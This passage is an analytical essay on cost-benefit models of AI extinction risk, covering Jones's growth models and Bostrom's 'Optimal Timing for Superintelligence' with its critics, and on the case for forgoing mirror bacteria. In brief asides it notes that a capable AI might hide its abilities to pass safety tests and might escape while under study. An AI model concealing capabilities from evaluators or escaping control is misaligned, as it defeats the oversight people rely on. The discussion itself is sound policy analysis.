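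The formula also gives absurd results for the very poor. At a curvature of 2, the value of life falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that the many people who live on less have lives not worth living. Jones chose his parameters to fit the United States, so his results are a poor guide to what all of humanity should accept.

The planner must also be able to stop. The online commentary *modifying jones ai dilemma model* calls society's ability to make a collective decision about AI "a big if". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with two developers racing each other. If deployment goes safely with probability *π*, costs *I*, and would cause each of them a loss of *D* if it went wrong, the planner deploys only when the prize exceeds

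$$\frac{I + 2(1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

The 2 is there because both developers suffer the loss. A developer who ignored the other's loss would leave it out and accept the same danger for a smaller prize, even without the fear that the rival might deploy first. With 8 billion people exposed, a company that counted only its own losses would ignore nearly all of the harm.

### When nobody knows the risk

Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the planner should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and never use it if the risk is 2%. If she thinks the two equally likely, Jones's formula implies that she should use AI for about seven and a half years, which carries a nearly 11% risk of extinction and raises expected welfare by just 0.6%. The gain is so small that it would make more sense to learn more about the risk first, if she could.

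*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people and does not consider what incentives it would have to help or harm them. If those incentives favoured helping, the risk could be lower than he assumes. But if the risk depends on incentives, it is also harder to choose a single figure for his formula.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models ordinary mortality and extinction risk together and argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year can expect to live another 100 years. If she also accounts for an unavoidable 1% yearly risk of extinction, she can expect only 50, so any other danger threatens half as many years of her life. Removing one danger therefore makes it more valuable to remove the rest, which is a reason to reduce several together.

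### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones's first paper compares using AI with not using it, but leaves out work to make AI safer. He considers that work in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where he assumes that people will develop AI anyway and that it carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. He also assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. Jones counts only the welfare of people alive today.

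With these inputs, Jones recommends spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, although in a third of the runs the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. Giving some weight to one future generation the size of the present one raised the original recommendation from 15.8% to 29.5%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

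The recommendations in this version, from March 2025, look too high given Jones's own inputs. At $10 million a life, eliminating all of the removable 0.5% risk is worth $50,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and remove only two-thirds of that risk. Jones appears to have treated ten years of costs as one year's. When we count the full cost, the first dollar of spending buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and people who care only about themselves should spend nothing.

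At a 5% risk, however, the same dollar would buy about two dollars' worth. AI researchers' median answer to some of AI Impacts' survey questions was 5%. Justifying large spending therefore requires a higher risk, more effective safety work or concern for future people. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considered.

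Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think democratic governments cannot base this policy on the value of all future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

Safety work also takes time. An online extension of Jones's first paper, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, lets the planner pause before using AI. Since a correction to its code in August 2025, it finds a pause worthwhile in some cases. As an illustration, if safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year and humanity faces a baseline risk of 0.1% a year from other causes, waiting improves the chance of survival until the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. Another year of waiting would then cut that risk by only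 0.1 percentage points, the same as the baseline risk it would add.

The central unknown in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) is how quickly safety research reduces the danger. In the main scenario, which relies on the judgements of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of it. Gan examines a policy under which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development plan. Because computing power keeps growing, the delayed plan needs a smaller share of it, and the company can use the rest for more safety research.

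Gan asks how unproductive safety research could be before such a company broke its promise to keep the monthly risk near 1% or its promise to delay development by no more than a year. In that worst case, the policy still lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

A permanent loss of control does not necessarily mean extinction, but if the two were equally bad, Jones's cutoffs would apply. With a utility curvature of 2, his planner would reject an 8% risk even for infinite consumption, but would accept it for 10% growth if AI also halved the death rate.

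## Nick Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery

In Charles Jones's model, longer lives could justify a far larger risk of extinction than economic growth could. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer life the main benefit. He asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be launched if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. He concludes that for them, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This was unexpected because he had long argued that reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

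### The heart patient

Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2023 that building superintelligence is riskier than playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of a global ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

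Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, she can expect to live for several months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it works she gains many healthier years. Suppose, for illustration, that she has six months left without surgery, and that surgery carries a 20% risk of death but gives her ten years if it succeeds. She would then live eight years on average with surgery and half a year without it, and most people would choose surgery.

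The comparison fits individuals better than humanity. Everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough, but humanity is not dying, because new people keep being born. Bostrom's calculation does not reflect this difference because he adopts the person-affecting view. He also leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation.

The heart patient also has less time. The average person has about 40 years left and could wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom accepts this, and most of the paper is about how long to wait.

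Treating ordinary ageing as a fatal disease also affects whether a cure counts as removing a harm or providing a pure benefit. If dying at 80 is a harm, curing ageing removes it, just as a bypass removes the danger from a blocked artery. But someone who thinks 80 healthy years are enough may regard another thousand as a pure benefit, and on Seana Shiffrin's view, a pure benefit is too weak a reason to endanger people without their consent.

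### The risk that life expectancy allows

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people would have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

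If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

$$(1 - x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad \text{or} \quad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1{,}400} \approx 97\%$$

If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would be

$$1 - \frac{40}{60} \approx 33\%$$

Both limits are higher if a successful launch also improves the quality of life. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, they rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

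A risk just below the limit would be a strange one to accept. At 96%, launching gives each person an average of 56 years, but that average combines a 96% chance that everyone dies that day with a 4% chance that people live for many centuries. Even someone with ordinary risk aversion, who squares the probability of success as in the earlier examples, would accept a risk of up to 83%, because the life she could gain is 35 times as long as the one she is risking.

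### How long to wait

If safety research can make the launch less dangerous, launching now or never are not the only options. Bostrom therefore calculates the waiting time that gives people the most years of life on average. His formula uses four quantities:

- *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%.
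- *m*<sub>1</sub> is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400, or about 0.07%.
- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year makes *r* about 0.105.

After *t* years the risk has fallen to *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The expected number of years a person has left is then

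$$E(t) = \frac{1 - e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies her chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years she would then have. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left[\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right]$$

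If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does more harm than good, so the best time is now. If safety improves by 10% a year, an initial risk of 20% justifies waiting about eight months, and one of 50% justifies waiting 9.4 years.

Each year of waiting lets some people die who might have lived for centuries, but it also lowers the risk for everyone else. As the risk shrinks, each 10% cut removes less of it. The cost and the gain balance when the risk has fallen to

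$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r} = \frac{0.0243}{0.1304} \approx 19\%$$

This figure does not depend on the initial risk. So even after a wait of 9.4 years, the best choice in the model is to launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone. For 8 billion people, that is about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

The table gives the best wait for other assumptions, and the last column gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile.

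| Yearly fall in risk | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 95% | Launch at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

For the slowest progress from 95%, Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. If progress is very slow, waiting is nearly useless unless the initial risk is extreme.

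However, Bostrom's death rate is too high for short waits. He chose 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 years left to live, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die this year and much more likely to die later. With the actual death rate, the best time to launch in the model would be when the risk had fallen to about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from an initial risk of 20% would grow from eight months to about 11 years. The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be many times longer than eight months.

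### Discounting, risk aversion and safety tests

Bostrom next discounts the future by 3% a year, which makes centuries of extra life much less valuable. With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait before launch therefore grows from eight months to 2.6 years, and with a starting risk of 50%, it grows to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, people have more reason to hurry. In that case, it is best to launch at once if the risk starts at 20%, and after 6.7 years if it starts at 50%.

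Bostrom adds risk aversion by supposing that each further year of life is worth a little less than the last. With his other assumptions unchanged, the waits become 1.1 and 8.4 years, and the risks at launch are 18% and 21%. He takes the degree of risk aversion from studies in health economics, but it is mild. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left would accept a 50% chance of immediate death in exchange for a 50% chance of living about 102 more years. Many people would refuse that bet, and nobody knows how people would value their thousandth year.

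Safety research may also speed up once researchers can study a finished system. In several of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after artificial general intelligence is built, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. Suppose the risk today is 20%, such a system is five years away, and safety research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. The best time to launch in the model is about nine months after the system is built, when the risk is about 9%. If people could build the system immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. The launch would come more than four years earlier, and the risk would be only slightly higher, at about 10%.

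Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The strategy assumes a finished system is harmless until launch, but a system able to kill everyone might escape or be stolen while researchers were still studying it. The developer must also be able to pause. Bostrom notes that the leading companies are now only a few months ahead of their competitors, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire.

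In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers can test it. Bostrom assumes that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so one with an 80% chance of killing everyone fails 80% of the time. For example, suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 5% risk or an 80% risk, which makes the average 42.5%. If it passes a test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises to

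$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 83\%$$

and the average risk falls to 18%. If it fails, the average rises to about 76%.

Developers who can use such tests can launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails, instead of choosing a launch date in advance. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing delays the launch by about a year and a half on average and lowers the risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly, because developers don't have to wait as long to launch safer systems. Tests increase the expected benefit in all eight scenarios, but by at most 4%. They would help less if a capable system could hide what it can do, as Olle Häggström fears, because a dangerous system might then pass as often as a safe one.

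### Who gains from an early launch

The best time to launch differs from person to person. If safety improves by 10% a year, a patient with about two years to live would maximise her life expectancy by accepting a launch at any risk below about 82%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects from a successful launch. If she cares only about how long she lives, she gains nothing by hurrying and should, for now, prefer to wait at any risk above zero.

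Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that if society gave extra weight to the people who are worst off, this would favour an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live to see a later, safer launch. He argues that concern for relatives changes little, because young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake offset grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's.

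He considers one view that supports the opposite conclusion, that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. It would give extra weight to the young, because a catastrophe would deprive them of a full life. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even when they are ill, but it does not show how much anyone would value living for centuries.

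Bostrom's argument about the poor also assumes that they would receive the treatment. His models give 1,400 years to everyone who survives the launch, and he sets aside the question of which countries and people would benefit most. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment and the others still had 40 years left. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the simple model would allow a risk of 77%, but nine people in ten would have risked their lives and gained no extra years. The average doesn't show this, so a concern for the worst off would also require some assurance about who gets the treatment.

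### Astronomical waste

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article in which he took the impersonal view. He thought that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, every year of delay would prevent an enormous number of people from existing. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would remove only a small part of the future, while extinction would remove all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years removes 1% of it.

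The two papers are consistent because they start from different moral views. In the 2003 article, Bostrom already noted that anyone who cares mainly about existing people has a reason to want speed as well as safety, since those people must live long enough to benefit. In the new paper, he still cites the older one for the claim that very long delays could be best on the impersonal view.

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder compared the risk from launching superintelligence with the risk of extinction from other causes while humanity waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks.

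The next table applies the same reasoning to different harms from delay. The assumed risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year for as long as necessary.

| What a year of waiting costs | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people now alive die (Bostrom's assumption) | 19% | 9 years |
| 0.8% of people now alive die (today's rate) | 6% | 20 years |
| A 0.1% risk that humanity dies out from another cause | 0.9% | 38 years |
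| One year of a billion-year future | 1 in 100 million | 170 years |

Online critics of the paper objected that its person-affecting premise had settled the answer in advance. One compared it to the outlook of someone willing to kill everyone who stood between him and his goal, and argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to stake everything on remote chances of immortality. The critic also thought that nearly any politician would regard universal infertility as a terrible catastrophe even if everyone now alive went on to live happily, though it would not be one on a view that counts only the welfare of existing people.

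Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as correct, or as the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex morality and is worth studying separately. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis, but the paper was already too long, and he says he may never write one. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste.

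That seems true of governments, but very little concern for the future would change the result. Launching could add at most about 10<sup>13</sup> years to the lives of people now alive. On Bostrom's older estimate of 10<sup>18</sup> years of future human life, each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected loss of 10<sup>16</sup> years. If a future year counts only a thousandth as much as a present one, this loss roughly cancels the whole benefit.

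People could also show concern for the future without accepting such large numbers. With an initial risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, Bostrom's best launch date gives each person an expected 910 years. If people gave up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait about 19.5 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

### Killing 97% for certain

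In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his simple model could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out what this implies. Suppose that killing 97% of people today would let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise slightly, from 40 years to

$$0.03 \times 1{,}400 = 42 \text{ years}$$

The model therefore implies that killing 7.76 billion people would be justified if it let the other 240 million live for centuries. The reader thought nearly everyone would find this horrible. Yet someone who cares even a little about future generations should think the original gamble is worse, because it has a 97% chance of leaving nobody, while the killing would leave 240 million people to rebuild. So if the killing is unacceptable, the gamble must be too.

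The same objection applies at lower risks. When the timing model justifies a launch at a 19% risk of extinction, it would also justify killing 1.5 billion people to give everyone else 1,400 years of life.

Bostrom answered that his simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the simple one leaves out. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also create extreme inequality between the survivors and the dead, which some people object to even when everyone had the same chance.

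He is right that inequality distinguishes the lottery from the gamble. People killed in the lottery could complain that others gained from their deaths, whereas nobody gains if the launch kills everyone. So someone could reject the lottery without having to reject the gamble. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is weaker, because a company that launches a system with a known 19% chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting technology progress. The reader's argument shows that raising average life expectancy is not enough to justify such a gamble, though it does not prove that every such gamble is wrong.

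### Outcomes worse than death

Other readers objected that some outcomes would be worse than death. People might use superintelligence to enslave or torment others, and medicine that could keep people alive for 1,400 years could also prolong their suffering. Bostrom's simple model excludes such outcomes by giving every year after the launch a positive value.

It is easy to add. Let *x* be the chance of extinction and *s* the chance that everyone lives through 1,400 years so bad that each one cancels a good year. Launching then improves people's prospects only if

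$$x + 2s < 97\%$$

so a 10% chance of lasting misery counts as much as a 20% chance of extinction. If a miserable year is ten times as bad as a good year is good, the 2 becomes an 11, and a 9% chance of misery is enough to rule out launching even with no risk of extinction.

These outcomes could also happen without superintelligence, for example under a permanent tyranny, as Richard Pettigrew's argument about miserable futures implies. Until someone estimates whether launching superintelligence makes them more likely, a limit based on the risk of extinction alone could be far too high.

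### Other ways to live longer

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that superintelligence could one day cure ageing, but they call "now or never" a false choice. Researchers can keep working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from narrower AI systems. People who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to make people immortal could almost certainly restore a well-preserved brain, and that preservation therefore gives a dying person better odds than superintelligence built in a hurry.

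Whether preservation gives a dying patient a better chance than launching superintelligence depends on the risk from the launch. Suppose she will die this year unless someone launches superintelligence now. If the launch has a 95% chance of killing everyone, preservation is better for her if it offers more than a 5% chance of revival. At a 19% risk, preservation would need to work more than 81% of the time, which few people would expect. Yudkowsky and Soares think a hurried launch would almost certainly kill everyone, so their advice is consistent with their forecast, but the case for it is weaker for someone with a lower estimate.

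Bostrom agreed that advances in cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures) or anti-ageing medicine would justify waiting longer for superintelligence. But he noted that hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics in the decades it has been available, and that progress against ageing has been slow. In the paper, Bostrom considers a breakthrough that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years might then make sense, because most people now alive would survive the wait, with no greater risk of dying than they now face over ten years.

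Still, Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models eight scenarios for the progress of safety research. This is a serious omission in a paper about timing. If narrower AI could deliver much of the medical benefit, the comparison with surgery would change, because the patient could take a drug to stay stable while surgeons improved the operation.

### Who agrees to the operation

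A heart patient can refuse surgery for reasons other than her life expectancy. One commenter pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that they want to live in a world they understand. The commenter argued that the calculation ignores most of this, as though a planner could schedule the operation without consulting the patient.

Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that an analysis of the options could help her. He had considered people's concern for their families, and he thought AI might help people understand the world better. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. He said that one can study the consequences without settling who should decide about superintelligence. He expected the actual decision to come from processes that were neither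 morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and wanted to know how the people involved might improve the result.

Häggström objected in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and he asked for agreement from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence. He thought that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, and would wonder why anyone was asking. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

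Häggström also accused Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way to avoid criticism. Readers could take the paper as a case for speed, but Bostrom could answer any critic by saying that he had only worked out what one moral view implies. The paper partly supports both men. Bostrom states at the beginning that he is using the person-affecting view, and at the end that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". But he also writes, without any such condition, that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. In the version on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, though in the version he posted to an online forum he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

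The weaker wording is better supported. Whether an early launch would raise life expectancy depends on the risk, the pace of safety research and the chance of a medical breakthrough, and nobody knows any of these. Even if it would, a launch would expose all 8 billion people to the same risk together, unlike surgery on a single patient, and most of them are well enough to wait.

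## Mirror bacteria and the case for forgoing a technology

In December 2024 a group of scientists argued that mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet built, could cause a catastrophe, and that people could get almost all of their benefits in safer ways. This is nearly the opposite of the case of Bostrom's heart patient, who accepts a dangerous operation because nothing else is likely to save her.

### What a mirror bacterium would be

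Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would contain the reversed form of every one of these molecules. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and the molecules would all have to be reversed at once.

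On its own, a mirror bacterium would function just like the ordinary bacterium it mirrors, but it would interact very differently with other life. Enzymes, antibodies and the receptors on our cells recognise other molecules largely by their shape, and most of them would fit a mirror molecule badly, like a left-handed glove on a right hand.

Chemists can already make large working mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA about a thousand units long. The smallest genome of any bacterium that grows by itself in a laboratory is roughly 500 times that length. Nobody has built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts, which would probably have to happen before anyone could build a mirror one. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, reports researchers' estimate that a mirror microbe is 10 to 30 years away and would cost about half a billion dollars.

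### How it might spread

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) is the main statement of the danger. Bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. It does this partly by cutting up foreign proteins and displaying the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. Mirror proteins resist this cutting, so Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria could multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants.

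Mirror bacteria might also have few natural enemies outside the body. The viruses that infect bacteria could not infect them, many predators might be unable to eat them, and most of the antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them. They could then persist in the environment and repeatedly infect new hosts.

The main obstacle to a mirror bacterium growing in the wild is finding food it can use. Many natural nutrients are chiral and would have the wrong handedness for it. But others have no handedness, and *E. coli* can grow on those alone.

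| Step in the argument | What people have observed | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| It could feed itself | Many ordinary bacteria grow without chiral nutrients | Mirror copies would too, and would find enough food outside a laboratory |
| It would evade immune systems | Isolated mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies | A whole mirror cell would escape many immune defences |
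| It would kill its hosts | Ordinary bacteria often cross the body's barriers | Mirror bacteria would also cross them and could multiply until the host died |
| It would outlast its rivals | Predators and viruses hold down ordinary bacteria | Having fewer enemies would make up for having less food |
| It would spread widely | Some invasive species spread rapidly where they have few predators | Mirror bacteria would do the same in many ecosystems |

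The inferences get weaker further down the table. It follows almost directly from chemistry that a mirror *E. coli* could grow on nutrients without handedness. Nobody has measured the balance of advantages that would determine whether it could compete in real soil. Adamala and colleagues say only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That could be an existential catastrophe, but they do not claim that everyone would die. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

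### A warning from people who might have built it

The article had 38 authors, among them the Nobel laureates Greg Winter and Jack Szostak and the genome pioneer Craig Venter. The technical report published with it had 299 pages and 24 authors, according to Myers's *Scientists Call for Halt to Creation of Mirror Bacteria*. Some members of the group had long hoped to create mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Most of the authors doubted at first that the risks were serious.

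They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria be banned and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from producing a full mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and suggested monitoring purchases of the building blocks of mirror DNA.

Their recommendation covers bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient that does not exist in nature. Evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and once such a bacterium existed, someone else could fairly easily engineer a version without the safeguard. Mirror antibiotics and mirror viruses could not protect whole ecosystems either. Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, quotes a statement in the technical report that releasing such viruses "would have little realistic prospect" of averting the damage.

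Adamala and colleagues would change their minds if "compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it. Physicists could argue that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, but there are no known mirror bacteria in nature to study, and growing one to see what happens would mean creating the organism whose safety is in doubt. Researchers can still expose immune cells to mirror molecules, and strong immune reactions would weaken the case for a ban. It is unclear whether such results could ever be reassuring enough, because they would not show how a living mirror cell behaves in a forest or a lung.

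The authors were willing to give up a goal of their own, which is a reason to take them seriously. At CERN, most of the people who reviewed the collider's safety worked for the laboratory that wanted to run it, whereas here some of the people best placed to build the technology argued against it. They gave up fairly little, though, because they recommended no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research and drugs, and wanted most research on synthetic cells to continue. Biologists gave up more in 1974, when they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species. They resumed most of that work under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year, and it later produced synthetic insulin and many other medicines.

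### Why little is lost by refusing

Mirror molecules are useful for some of the same reasons that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that enzymes quickly break down many ordinary protein drugs but not their mirror versions, which could therefore last longer in the body. Mirror drugs are also less likely to provoke an immune reaction. Mirror bacteria could make these drugs, much as ordinary bacteria now make insulin. More speculatively, doctors might put mirror bacteria into patients to deliver treatment.

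Chemists can make mirror molecules without any living organism. The World Health Organization therefore sees few foreseeable benefits from mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition (*Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). By refusing to build mirror bacteria, people would give up only whatever advantage the bacteria have over chemical synthesis for making the same drugs.

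Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that mirror drugs would save 10 million lives, and that chemists could make enough of them to save all but 10,000 of those people without mirror bacteria. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people, building the bacteria saves lives on average only if the risk is below

$$\frac{10{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 \text{ in } 800{,}000$$

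If there were no other way to make the drugs, all 10 million lives would depend on the bacteria, and the limit would be 1 in 800.

The decision therefore requires only a judgement about whether the risk is above roughly one in a million, not an exact probability. Even a sceptic might struggle to argue that it is lower. Suppose she gives only a one in ten chance to each of five steps: the bacterium escapes, feeds itself in the wild, evades immune systems, kills its hosts and spreads worldwide. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths. She could still approve of the project if she thought one of the steps was nearly impossible.

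Forgoing mirror bacteria is the better choice even for someone who maximises expected value and counts only people now alive, so the case against them needs neither a gamble test nor Jonas's rule that nobody may stake humanity, whatever the benefit. The case also fits Gardiner's three conditions for precaution unusually well, because nobody knows the odds, the extra gains are small and the worst outcome is intolerable. Forgoing mirror bacteria also gives up no protection against other dangers such as war, pandemics or old age.

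The argument does depend on how good the substitute is, and that is partly a forecast. WHO says that advances in chemical synthesis "could" meet the need for drugs. The British Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of an expert meeting that January, is less optimistic. Some mirror molecules with strong medical potential are currently impossible to make at scale by chemistry, and the experts called large-scale production a key motive for developing mirror organisms. If the chemical route would lose a million lives instead of 10,000, the limit on the risk rises to 1 in 8,000, and the sceptic's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would then favour building the bacteria. (It would not if she also counted future generations.)

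### The critics

John Glass, who also co-wrote the article, told *Nature* in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). But one expert interviewed by Cara (2026) in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* took the threat "not at all" seriously, because nobody has come close to making such an organism. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that a mirror bacterium would need a full parallel set of enzymes, membranes and chemical pathways that all worked together, and that nobody knows whether it would survive outside a controlled laboratory.

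These doubts are partly about timing. If mirror bacteria are 50 years away, the risk is less urgent, but they will be no safer once someone creates them. Renouncing a technology that proves impossible also gives up no benefits.

The British experts' more direct objection was that the mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system may also make it less harmful, for example by preventing it from invading its host's cells. They did not know which effect would be stronger. Adamala and colleagues reply that a mirror bacterium might not need special means of attack if nothing stopped it from growing. The British experts partly agreed, noting that it might act like a cancer by using up oxygen, nutrients and space. They also pointed out that some current antibiotics could treat infected people. WHO agrees that a few drugs could, but warns that the bacteria might become resistant and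 that protecting every affected species would probably be impossible.

Other critics distrusted the motives behind the warning. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, quoted one who thought a warning about a distant hazard let scientists avoid harder questions about the origin of Covid-19 and the regulation of risky virus research. That may be a fair complaint about priorities, but it doesn't affect whether mirror bacteria are dangerous. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, thought the warning understated the urgency. He expected mirror organisms within about five years and thought ordinary bacteria with some mirror genes were already feasible.

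The most practically important dispute is over how much chemistry a ban would block. The British experts warned that if governments banned everything called "mirror life", useful work on drugs and materials could stop. They suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA instead, which would still allow short strands for use as drugs. Even that limit could hinder research on storing data in mirror DNA, which lasts longer than ordinary DNA.

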